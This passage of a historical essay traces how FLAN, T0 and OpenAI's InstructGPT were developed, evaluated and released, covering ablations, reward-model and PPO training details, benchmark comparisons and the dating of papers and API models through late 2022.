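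Wei and colleagues tested whether the model could do a kind of task it had not been trained on by holding out a whole cluster of tasks at a time. For the translation tests, for example, they trained a model on every cluster except translation. They also removed closely related clusters, so the model they tested on natural language inference had not been trained to recognize paraphrases either. "FLAN" in the paper therefore refers to several models, each trained from the same base on a different selection of tasks.

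This was a harder test than the one Mishra and colleagues had used in April, when the training set included at least one task from every category. It still depended on someone's judgment about which tasks belonged together, and Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### FLAN's results against GPT-3

In the final version of the paper, FLAN beats zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and beats few-shot GPT-3 on 10. The scores below, in percent, show how much the result varied. FLAN's scores are averages over the templates for each test.

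| Test | FLAN's base model, zero-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 (inference) | 39.6 | 47.7 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 41.8 | 77.4 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 81.0 | 80.2 | 60.5 | 77.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 3.2 | 18.6 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| HellaSwag (choice of ending) | 57.0 | 56.4 | 78.9 | 79.3 |

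Comparing FLAN with its base model is more informative than comparing it with GPT-3, because it isolates the effect of instruction tuning. On OpenBookQA, instruction tuning added more than 35 points. On BoolQ, FLAN scored almost 20 points more than zero-shot GPT-3, but the base model scored slightly higher than FLAN, so instruction tuning cannot explain the lead over GPT-3. On Natural Questions, FLAN answered far more questions correctly than its base model, but fewer than GPT-3 with examples.

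Instruction tuning helped least on tasks that already amounted to continuing a text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a word refers to), most of which were written as unfinished sentences. Wei and colleagues suggest that instructions are largely redundant for such tasks because choosing a sentence's ending is close to what a base model already learns to do.

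The count of 20 uses the best template for each dataset, chosen by testing the templates on labeled examples, usually 200. The prompt contained no examples, but its wording was chosen using correct answers. Sanh and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had tuned GPT-3's prompts in much the same way, so this may not have given FLAN an advantage.

Wei and colleagues tested the base model with prompts written for GPT-3 instead of the ones they used for FLAN, because it scored near zero on most tasks that required writing when given plain instructions. For example, when they asked it to translate "The dog runs." into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

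FLAN also failed at some simple requests. It could not reliably return the second word of a sentence, the kind of task GPT-2 had failed in the Turking Test. When asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish. Wei and colleagues did not test summarization because most documents in the summarization datasets exceeded the model's 1,024-token input limit.

### Which parts of FLAN's training mattered

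Wei and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or vary one part of a method to measure its effect. In one, they trained models on one to seven clusters and tested them on three others. Scores generally rose as they added clusters, though sentiment analysis contributed little, and the gains showed no sign of leveling off at seven. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised scores by almost 10% on average. Using more templates for each dataset made very little difference. This surprised them, because they had written ten per dataset to keep the model from depending on any one wording.

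In a later ablation, Wei and colleagues tested whether the instructions mattered or whether training on many tasks would have been enough. The model trained with instructions averaged 55.2 across four held-out types of task. A model trained on the same examples, each preceded only by its dataset's name, averaged 46.6 when tested with instructions and 47.0 when tested with names. A model trained on bare inputs and outputs averaged 37.3. Most of the gap between this model and the one trained with instructions was in answering factual questions, reading comprehension and translation. On natural language inference, the model trained and tested with names did better than FLAN, but Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to one test with 56 examples.

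In the last of the main ablations, Wei and colleagues applied the same training to models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. All five improved on the tasks they had trained on. On new tasks, instruction tuning improved the two largest models but made the three smaller ones worse.

### T0 and its public collection of prompts

T0 used the same basic method, but its prompts came from a much larger group of people. BigScience members built a tool for writing prompts and used it to collect contributions from 36 people. Anyone who had prompts accepted for at least three datasets became a co-author. Sanh and colleagues encouraged variety, and some prompts describe a whole situation. In one, an administrator of the question-and-answer site Quora asks the model whether two posts are the same question and can be merged.

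T0 was built on a version of Google's T5. T5 had originally learned to fill in missing parts of a text, and Google researchers had then trained it further to continue text, as GPT-3 does. Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned this version on 39 datasets, with about eight prompts for each. They held out several types of task at once and tested a single model on all of them, whereas Wei and colleagues had trained a new model for each held-out cluster. The T0 design is closer to ordinary use, in which a person has one model and may ask it for anything.

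T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger. It did so on every inference test, unlike the T5 model it started from. The exceptions were HellaSwag and Winogrande, which tests what a word in a sentence refers to. On HellaSwag, T0's median score rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt, which supports the idea that instructions add nothing to tasks of this kind. But the same change had little effect on Winogrande.

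The T0 researchers also tested how much prompt wording mattered. They gave GPT-3 ten prompts for RTE, an inference test with two possible answers. With the prompt that matched OpenAI's published one, GPT-3 scored 58.8%, below the 63.5% OpenAI had reported. Its median score on the other nine was 52.96%, close to chance. Training T0 on more prompts per dataset usually raised its median scores and made them depend less on wording. Training on more datasets also raised the scores, but did not consistently make the model less sensitive to wording.

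T0++, a variant trained on 55 datasets, learned to give short answers in the expected format, but those answers could be false. It answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism. The training method did not include human feedback on the model's answers.

Both teams compared their models with the base version of GPT-3. Wei and colleagues used the scores in the GPT-3 paper, and Sanh and colleagues used davinci, the base model on OpenAI's API, for their test of prompt wording. By then, OpenAI's instruction-following models had been in beta for months. Neither study shows how FLAN or T0 compared with those models, though OpenAI later tested this itself. The results also don't support the idea that Google or BigScience had moved ahead of OpenAI by the autumn of 2021.

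### Did instruction tuning need a very large model?

FLAN's results on size contradict T0's. Instruction tuning made the 8-billion-parameter version of FLAN worse at new tasks, but it improved T0 at both 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T5's original training on filling in gaps may have prepared it better than the ordinary next-word training of FLAN's base model, and that the BigScience prompts may have helped because they were longer and more varied. They did not run an experiment to separate the two explanations. The difference in prompts might also explain why additional wordings of each task helped T0 but hardly affected FLAN.

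T0 makes it unlikely that instruction tuning works only in models with tens of billions of parameters. Such a limit would have made instruction tuning hard to develop before GPT-3, and would fairly easily explain the delay between GPT-3 and FLAN. But Khashabi and colleagues had already used the 11-billion-parameter T5 for UnifiedQA in May 2020, the month of the GPT-3 paper. T0 needed an adapted version of that model and a large collection of prompts, but not a larger network, so someone might have produced something like it well before 2021. The improvements that Mishra and colleagues found with a 140-million-parameter model also suggest that instruction tuning did not require a very large model.

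FLAN's finding may still hold for models built like GPT-3. But even for these models, the threshold could be anywhere between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters, because Wei and colleagues tested no sizes in that range.

### What changed between FLAN's versions

The FLAN paper went through five versions in 158 days. The changes are easier to follow than in most papers because Wei and colleagues logged them at the end.

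| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 3, 2021 | Reports beating zero-shot GPT-3 on 19 of 25 tasks |
| 2 | October 5, 2021 | Raises the count to 20; adds tests with examples in the prompt and a check for test questions in the pretraining text |
| 3 | Between versions 2 and 5 | Corrects the size of the pretraining text |
| 4 | Between versions 2 and 5 | Adds the ablation on instructions, sample outputs and newer related work |
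| 5 | February 8, 2022 | Adds a comparison with another Google model, GLaM; moves the ablation on instructions into the main text |

The count rose from 19 to 20 because Wei and colleagues changed which TriviaQA questions they scored FLAN on, not because the model improved. In the first version they used a set of 11,313 questions, while OpenAI had tested GPT-3 on a subset of 7,993. FLAN's score with the best template was 56.7% on the full set and 68.1% on the subset, so switching to the subset put it above GPT-3's zero-shot score of 64.3%. Both counts are correct for the versions that report them, but 20 is the better figure because it compares the two models on the same questions.

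The ablation on instructions is a more important addition. The September version showed that training on many tasks with instructions improved performance on new ones, but not how much of the improvement came from the instructions. Wei and colleagues answered that question only in the fourth version. By the final version, they counted natural-language instructions among the keys to the method's success, along with the number of datasets and the size of the model. FLAN's evidence that instructions matter therefore dates to between October 2021 and February 2022. Mishra and colleagues had reported evidence for the same claim, on a much smaller model, in April 2021.

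The final version also identifies the base model as LaMDA-PT, the pretrained model behind Google's dialogue system LaMDA. The comparison with GLaM must be a late addition too, since the GLaM paper's identifier dates from December 2021.

The change log is useful, but Wei and colleagues list one correction under both the second version and the third. They reduced their figure for the pretraining text from 2.81 trillion tokens to 2.49 trillion. Only comparing the versions could show which entry is right.

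In the last version, dated February 8, 2022, Wei and colleagues cited the InstructGPT paper a month before it reached arXiv. Their reference gives the address of the PDF that OpenAI had posted on its own site on January 27. Unless they had seen a private draft, they must have added the passage within those 12 days. The citation shows that researchers at a rival company were reading the paper before its arXiv date, and it is a good reason to use January 27 as the date the paper became public.

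### The two papers at ICLR

The ICLR calendar was the same for both papers, but it is more useful for dating T0.

| Event | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint | September 3, 2021 | October 15, 2021 |
| Submission deadline | October 5, 2021 | October 5, 2021 |
| Second version of preprint | October 5, 2021 | December 13, 2021 |
| End of discussion with reviewers | November 22, 2021 | November 22, 2021 |
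| Decision | January 24, 2022 | January 24, 2022 |
| Last version of preprint | February 8, 2022 | March 17, 2022 |
| Conference | April 25–29, 2022 | April 25–29, 2022 |
| First preprint to start of conference | 234 days | 192 days |

Sanh and colleagues had to submit a full paper by October 5, ten days before the preprint appeared. The deadline is therefore the better date for when T0 existed in some form, and using it reduces the gap between the two studies from 42 days to at most 32.

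The reviewers cannot have prompted the new TriviaQA score, because Wei and colleagues posted it on the day of the submission deadline. This second version may well be close to the text they submitted. The reviewers may have asked for the ablation on instructions, which appeared between October 5 and February 8, a period that includes the reviews and the whole discussion. But the change log gives no reason for the addition, and Wei and colleagues could have decided on it themselves. By then they also had T0 to respond to, and they discuss it in the final version as work released after their own first preprint.

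T0's second version came three weeks after the review discussion ended and six weeks before the decision, so it may have been a revision in response to reviews. The third came 52 days after the decision. Sanh and colleagues labeled it an ICLR "Spotlight", a distinction for selected papers, "with extended discussion", so it contains material beyond the conference paper. Its comparison with FLAN could date from any time after September 3, and because the discussion was extended, the October preprint may not have included the same comparison.

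When Wei and colleagues presented FLAN at ICLR 2022, the preprint was more than seven months old and OpenAI had already made InstructGPT the default on its API. Dating FLAN and T0 by the conference would place both after InstructGPT and hide which of the two appeared first.

### When the two projects began

Wei and colleagues say who started FLAN but not when. Maarten Bosma had the original idea and built the first version, and Kelvin Guu proposed holding out clusters of tasks. They also thank Daniel De Freitas Adiwardana, who worked on LaMDA-PT, for helping start the project and giving them access to computing power.

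A Google paper on generating programs, with an identifier from August 2021, had already used FLAN's base model. Bosma co-authored that paper too, so at least one member of the FLAN team was working with the model by that summer. He may have begun training it on instructions before or after the programming experiments. The evidence therefore gives no useful earliest date for the start of FLAN, but the work must have begun long enough before the September 3 preprint to allow for the experiments and writing.

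The range for T0 is narrower. Colin Raffel, who also led the work on T5, proposed the research direction and trained all the models. He started from an adapted T5 described in a paper with an April 2021 identifier by two colleagues and Brian Lester, who also co-authored FLAN. Raffel probably trained T0 between April and the ICLR deadline on October 5, though he could have started earlier if he had access to the adapted model before the paper came out.

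Training took up only a small part of those months. Sanh and colleagues report that one run of T0 took 27 hours on a group of Google's specialized processors, and that all the runs in the study took about 270 hours, or a little over 11 days if run one after another. Collecting prompts from 36 people, checking them and choosing the datasets must have taken much longer. The team calls FLAN concurrent work, and they very likely did begin before seeing its preprint, since starting afterward would have left them only 32 days to do everything.

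If the April date is roughly right, T0 came after OpenAI's instruction-following model of January 2021. FLAN probably did too, but its start is undated, and Bosma could have had an early version working before then. Sanh and colleagues thank Ruiqi Zhong, the first author of the April paper on meta-tuning, for early discussions about their project. Those discussions might narrow T0's start date further if any participant could date them.

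### Open weights for T0, a later release for FLAN

BigScience released the weights (the numerical values of the parameters) of every model trained for the T0 paper, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the models. It also released the prompts and the tool used to write them. The paper's March 17, 2022 version links to all of these, so they were released by that date, possibly as early as the first preprint.

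Sanh and colleagues estimated that dozens of organizations could already repeat the work, with cost as the main obstacle. They reasoned that withholding the models would have done little to prevent misuse and would mainly have affected researchers with less money.

Google published FLAN's method and templates but did not release the weights of the 137-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues mention that a model of this size was expensive to run, but do not give that as a reason for keeping it private. FLAN's base model was also part of Google's work on dialogue, and the company had not released its chat systems either. Since other researchers could imitate FLAN but not use it, the preprint is its main public event of 2021.

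Flan-T5, a version of T5 fine-tuned on a larger collection of instruction data, brought the FLAN name to a model that outsiders could download. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues attribute it to a 2022 paper by Hyung Won Chung and colleagues. Chronologies usually place the release in October 2022, about 13 months after the first FLAN preprint and a month before ChatGPT. Longpre and colleagues confirm the year but not the month, so October is less certain than the arXiv dates for FLAN and T0. If the October date is correct, and if Google had released no earlier FLAN model, Flan-T5 was the first with open weights.

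Longpre and colleagues report that Flan-T5 beat earlier publicly available methods by 3% to more than 17%, depending on the test. They found that it helped to balance the tasks and to train on a mix of prompts with and without examples. Longpre's co-authors included Jason Wei, first author of the FLAN paper, and Albert Webson, who had helped lead T0.

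## InstructGPT: a year of use before the paper

Wei and colleagues and the T0 team trained their models on datasets that researchers had built for other purposes. OpenAI instead paid contractors to write requests and answers, trained GPT-3 on them, and gave API customers access to the model in January 2021. It then used those customers' requests as most of the prompts for the later training that the InstructGPT paper describes. OpenAI published the paper on January 27, 2022, about a year after customers got access to the earlier model.

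### How the work began

Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, recalled the start of the project in a 2022 talk for Scale AI, which supplied some of the contractors. *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022) quotes him as saying that his team had pursued human feedback as "just a research direction" before OpenAI commercialized GPT-3. When OpenAI was about to launch the API, a team member suggested developing a more user-friendly way to interact with the models. The team saw promising early results from reinforcement learning and decided to put much more effort into it.

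The API launched on June 11, 2020, so by Ouyang's account the idea dates from roughly the spring of that year. His account fits the published record, since he and Jeff Wu were also working on the summarization study that OpenAI published that September. Scale AI posted the article 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its success cannot have influenced his memory. But the remark about the API launch is Andresen's paraphrase, and "about to launch" could mean weeks or months.

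Paul Christiano wrote a hiring notice, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, after the API had opened and before he left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. He said his team had been fine-tuning GPT-3 with a reward function learned from human feedback. He also said it would be much better to have "an API that was trying to help the user", which suggests that customers did not yet have an instruction-following model.

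The contractors' prompts provide a firmer limit, which does not depend on anyone's memory of when the project started. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to base some prompts on uses that people had named when applying for API access. The contractors must have written those prompts after OpenAI opened applications on June 11, 2020. The first instruction-following model was trained on them, so its training ended between June 2020 and its release in January 2021.

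The departures of two authors also support a start in 2020. Christiano gave his leaving date as the end of January 2021. A forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, suggests that Amanda Askell left that winter. Christiano's departure is stronger evidence because he is a primary author of the paper. If he did his share of the work while at OpenAI, as the first-page note indicates, a substantial part of the project was complete before February 2021.

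Christiano's authorship doesn't narrow the start to a particular month, though, because he may have received credit partly for helping develop the general method since 2017. According to the same forum thread, Jan Leike had recently joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team. Leike and Ryan Lowe led the team for the InstructGPT paper, so Christiano's contribution probably dates mostly from 2020 and Leike's from 2021.

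Work on a model for general requests therefore probably began between the spring and autumn of 2020. It could have begun earlier if research on human feedback in general counts, but Ouyang said that research was already under way when someone proposed the new goal.

### Contractors write the first prompts

OpenAI needed prompts written as instructions to train a model to follow them, but its customers seldom sent any. They had learned to give GPT-3 examples or the beginning of a text to continue, because it worked better that way. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to write three kinds of prompt instead.

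For the first kind, contractors made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For the second, they wrote an instruction and several questions with answers, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked positive or negative. The third kind matched the uses named in API applications. To keep the applicants anonymous, a separate contractor first turned their descriptions into vaguer tasks.

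The second kind produced several training examples from each instruction. If a contractor wrote five questions with answers for an instruction, the researchers made five training examples, each with a different question to answer and the other four shown with their answers. The 11,295 contractor prompts in the final training data therefore came from a smaller number of instructions.

The contractors' answers to these prompts were also short. Half were no longer than 18 tokens, and the average was 38, compared with 88 for answers to customers' prompts. The first model therefore learned largely from brief answers, often to prompts that contained worked examples, much like the few-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper. Ouyang and colleagues trained it without reinforcement learning, on only part of the written answers they eventually collected. They do not give the size of that part.

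### The January 2021 beta

Ouyang and colleagues date the launch only to "early 2021", but OpenAI gave the month as January 2021 in its announcement on January 27, 2022. OpenAI also wrote there that the models had been in beta for more than a year. If OpenAI meant this literally, the launch fell between January 1 and January 26, 2021. People often use such phrases loosely, however, so the month is more certain than the range of days.

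The first model was called davinci-instruct-beta, after davinci, the largest GPT-3 model on the API. In 2023, OpenAI listed it among the models it would retire on January 4, 2024, which confirms the name but not the launch date. A later model was called davinci-instruct-beta-v3, so "the instruct beta" does not necessarily refer to the model of January 2021.

When OpenAI started the beta, it posted a message in its developers' Slack channel saying that it might train future models on their prompts. Slack timestamps each message, so anyone who kept a copy could probably identify the launch date.

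Customers tried the models in the Playground, a web page for sending prompts to the API's models. Whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model, they saw an alert that OpenAI might use their prompts for training. They had to select the InstructGPT models themselves because the ordinary GPT-3 models remained the default until January 27, 2022.

The data also gives a rough idea of how many people used the beta. The last stage of training used 31,144 customer prompts, an average of 6.01 per customer, or about 5,200 customers. The true number was probably higher, because Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, set aside some customers for testing and left out prompts from customers who were running the models in their own products. But the prompts accumulated over an unknown part of 2021, so the figure does not show how many people had access in January.

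Some customers had already built the models into products, which is good evidence that the beta was more than a small trial. This supports using January 2021 as the date when instruction tuning first reached a product.

The models received little public attention at first. On November 18, 2021, the day OpenAI ended the API's waiting list, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) described the "Instruct series" as one of the most significant additions to the service. It presented the models as specialized versions of GPT-3 that gave developers more control over the results. For example, a developer could have them identify the topic of a scientific paper and summarize it in one simple sentence.

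The article did not mention human feedback or the contractors, so ten months after the launch its readers could learn that the product existed but not how OpenAI had trained it. A later company update, quoted in Weights & Biases' *New Versions of GPT 3 and Codex via the OpenAI API*, links the Instruct series to OpenAI's alignment research, so the name refers to the InstructGPT models.

### How customers' prompts entered the training

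The researchers trained the paper's models in three steps, and customers supplied a larger share of the prompts at each one.

| Training step | Contractors' prompts | Customers' prompts | Total | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | 11% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | 80% |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | 100% |

The customers' prompts came from people using the early instruction-following models, so OpenAI could not have collected them before the beta began. OpenAI must therefore have trained the paper's reward model and PPO models after the launch. The team may have trained experimental versions earlier, as Ouyang's recollection suggests, but those would have used other prompts.

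In the first step, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers, making 16 passes through the data. After the first pass, the model became worse at predicting answers it had not seen, which is usually a reason to stop. They continued because further passes improved both its reward-model scores and people's ratings of its output.

In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking $K$ answers produces $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. This is much cheaper than asking a person about every pair separately. The 33,207 prompts could have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties, which the researchers discarded.

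The reward model learned from these comparisons by minimizing the following loss, a number that is lower when the model's scores agree with people's choices:

$$L = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})}\right)$$

This is the loss for one prompt, and the researchers averaged it over the dataset. In each pair, $r_{\text{preferred}}$ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred, and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the other answer's score. Each term in the sum is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the contractor's choice.

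A pair's loss is about 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss, which raises preferred answers' scores relative to the others.

When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning details that did not carry over to new cases. Each answer appeared in several pairs, so the model was trained on the same text repeatedly. Processing all the pairs for a prompt together solved the problem and took less computation.

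The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the language model had 175 billion, because larger reward models took more compute and were sometimes unstable in training. In an appendix, Ouyang and colleagues say they built it from a GPT-3 model already trained on public datasets, including BoolQ and OpenBookQA, "mostly for historical reasons". In the main text, however, they say they started from the supervised model. The appendix remark suggests that the team had earlier experimented with training on research datasets. They don't say when, or whether those experiments were related to following instructions.

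In the third step, the language model answered customers' prompts and PPO adjusted it to maximize this quantity:

$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

$E$ stands for an average, and the first term, $r_\theta(x,y)$, is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from the supervised model. In it, $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the supervised model give to the answer. The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8. The model produced about 256,000 answers during this step, or roughly eight per prompt.

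They added the last term because their first reinforcement learning experiments made the model worse at some standard tests. They called this decline an "alignment tax" and worried that companies would avoid methods that made their models less capable. Mixing in the original training text reduced the decline without making people like the answers less. In the paper, "InstructGPT" normally means a model trained with this extra term.

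Training the largest supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and training the largest InstructGPT model took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. At a sustained 10 petaflop/s, the InstructGPT run would take six days, so training time cannot explain the year between the beta and the paper.

Working with contractors probably took up much more of that year. The team hired about 40 of them through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing website, and chose them with tests that included identifying sensitive text and ranking answers. It answered their questions in a shared chat room and revised their instructions as the project went on. At one stage, the team asked contractors to judge whether an answer was potentially harmful, but it dropped the question because answering required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

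The instructions to contractors also changed, from putting helpfulness first when labeling the training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues do not date either set of instructions.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

In the main test, contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose requests had not been in the training data. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 percentage points. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 model.

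GPT-3 did better when its prompt began with worked examples, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, plus or minus 4 points. Two authors had competed to find a good set of examples. Each spent an hour trying out prompts on GPT-3, and the set with the best reward model scores won. The 71% is therefore more relevant than the 85% to a skilled GPT-3 user, though such a user might have spent longer than an hour on a prompt for one task.

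The test prompts may also have favored InstructGPT, because people had written them for instruction-following models. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to ordinary GPT-3 models, and the results changed little. They also hired people who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the people who had.

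A harder problem to fix was that the judges had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted, usually without knowing what the answer was for. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge most comparisons. When more than one contractor judged the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time.

InstructGPT was also more accurate on tasks based on a supplied text, such as summarization. It included information that was not in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it often went along with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before adding that no scientific evidence supported them.

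Some scores on research datasets fell despite the extra training term. The zero-shot results below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, each on its test's usual scale.

| Test | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.2 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 59.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| RTE (inference) | 56.3 | 66.8 |
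| HellaSwag (choice of ending) | 78.1 | 80.7 |

The model customers preferred was therefore not better at everything. A historian who judged progress only by tests like DROP would miss most of what changed between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and might conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse.

### InstructGPT against FLAN and T0

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the datasets behind FLAN and T0 could have produced a similar model. They trained one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN data and another on the T0++ data. The T0++ data had 96 million examples and the FLAN data had 1.2 million, so they used about a million from each. They kept the version of each model that their own reward model scored highest.

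Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time and to the T0-trained model 79% of the time (±4 points for each). The FLAN and T0 models did better than GPT-3 with no examples in its prompt and about as well as GPT-3 with a good set of them. Both did slightly worse than OpenAI's supervised model, which was trained without reinforcement learning, so RLHF was not the whole reason for InstructGPT's lead.

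Ouyang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the kinds of request in the datasets. Research datasets concentrate on tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also suspect that research datasets are less varied than what real users send.

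Every comparison used the same base model, so a difference in size or original training cannot explain the result. But the test used prompts from OpenAI's customers and relied on OpenAI's contractors, and InstructGPT had trained on data from both groups. The test shows that the FLAN and T0 datasets were a poor match for what API customers wanted, but not that InstructGPT would beat Google's FLAN at inference or reading comprehension, which were among the tasks Wei and colleagues set out to improve.

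The researchers do not report a test of OpenAI's January 2021 model against FLAN. Like the paper's supervised model, the January model learned only from written answers, but it had trained on fewer of them, and the researchers had used their later reward model to choose the final supervised model. The early beta therefore shows that OpenAI had an instruction-following product first, but not that this product was already better for customers than anything trained on the FLAN data eight months later.

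### When the experiments ended

OpenAI very probably ran the comparison with T0 after the T0 preprint appeared on October 15, 2021, so it was still running experiments for the paper more than eight months after the beta began.

The project seems to have continued for even longer. Ouyang and colleagues write that OpenAI chose API users from a waiting list "for most of the duration of this project". The waiting list ended on November 18, 2021, so they apparently considered the project still active after that date, though they may have been counting the time spent writing the paper.

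The T0 comparison is better evidence for dating than the truthfulness tests, because the T0 and InstructGPT papers have no authors in common. The truthfulness tests used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common false beliefs, which appeared on arXiv in September 2021. Jacob Hilton co-authored both the TruthfulQA and InstructGPT papers, so the InstructGPT team could have had the questions before they were public.

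The paper's reference list includes two papers with arXiv identifiers from January 2022, one of them about Google's LaMDA. The authors must have added those references that month or later. They may have done so after the announcement, since the arXiv version came out in March.

### The announcement, the preprint and the conference

OpenAI created a public repository for the paper's sample outputs on the afternoon of January 24, 2022, California time (1:15 a.m. Universal Time on January 25), according to a copy of the records for OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022). The company was evidently preparing the release by then. Three days later, it announced the models, posted the paper on its own site and made the updated models the default on the API.

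| Event | Date | Days from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| First model in beta | January 2021 | 361 to 391 before |
| SiliconANGLE describes the Instruct series | November 18, 2021 | 70 before |
| Announcement and paper on OpenAI's site | January 27, 2022 | 0 |
| arXiv version | March 4, 2022 | 36 after |
| NeurIPS deadline for full papers | May 19, 2022 | 112 after |
| NeurIPS decisions | September 14, 2022 | 230 after |
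| NeurIPS opens | November 28, 2022 | 305 after |

OpenAI's *InstructGPT Model Card* (2022), a short technical description from the time of the announcement, gives the "model date" as January 2022. That date is reasonable for the models in the paper, but a history compiled from model cards would place InstructGPT a year after customers began using the first version.

Press reports are not independent evidence for the longer history. The Decoder's *OpenAI*, a report on the announcement, repeated the company's statement that the models had been in beta for about a year. It also said that InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters, although OpenAI had trained three sizes, up to 175 billion. It probably made this mistake because OpenAI had emphasized how well the smallest model did.

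Jan Leike submitted the paper to arXiv on March 4, 2022, at 7:04 a.m. Universal Time, which was late on March 3 in California. The 36-day delay doesn't indicate when the research ended, because the paper was already publicly available on OpenAI's site. The arXiv record does show that every number in the paper existed by March 4, because Ouyang and colleagues never replaced the first version.

The NeurIPS conference came much later, opening on November 28, 2022. It required full papers by May 19 and told authors its decisions on September 14. Submissions were limited to nine pages, not counting references and appendices, so the authors had to shorten the main text of their preprint. They could also revise the paper until October 12, the deadline for final versions, so the arXiv paper is the safer source for dating a particular result.

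When NeurIPS opened, customers had been using OpenAI's instruction-following models for about 22 months. OpenAI released ChatGPT two days later, so a chronology based on conference dates would place InstructGPT and ChatGPT in the same week.

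## The API models of 2022 and how they were trained

When OpenAI announced the InstructGPT paper on January 27, 2022, it also made a group of models called InstructGPT the default on its API. The first API model that OpenAI documented as trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the paper, was text-davinci-003, which came out ten months later. OpenAI had trained its predecessors, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, with a form of supervised fine-tuning it called FeedME. Many readers assumed that the models made default in January had been trained by the method in the paper.

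| Model | Available from | Base model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | January 27, 2022 (inferred) | davinci, the largest GPT-3 model | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | March 15, 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | November 28, 2022 | Probably code-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model |

OpenAI disclosed the training methods in its "Model index for researchers", a documentation page it has since removed. Papers that reproduce the descriptions include *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) and *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023).

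### Dating the three models

The date for text-davinci-001 is the least certain because OpenAI did not use that name in its January announcement. It only wrote that "updated versions" of the InstructGPT models were now the default. The name was in use by the time text-davinci-002 came out, when a user on OpenAI's forum compared the two models.

OpenAI released text-davinci-002 along with new features for inserting text into the middle of a document and editing text on request. The forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3* dates the release to March 15, 2022, and Weights & Biases had reprinted OpenAI's notice by April. In the Chinese version of their outside history of the models, *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源* ("Tracing the origins of GPT-3.5's abilities"), Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) place the beta test of code-davinci-002 between April and July. But OpenAI's notice had already listed it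 among the models that customers could use. The history also misdates the GPT-3 paper to July 2020, as the AI Index report does.

Several independent records date text-davinci-003 to November 28, 2022. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives that date, and Jan Leike discussed the model on Twitter the same day. *Merge pull request #38 from openai/dev/atty/text-davinci-003* (Anadkat, 2022) updated OpenAI's public developer guide to recommend the new model and is timestamped 5:34 p.m. Pacific time that day.

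### A new base model under an old name

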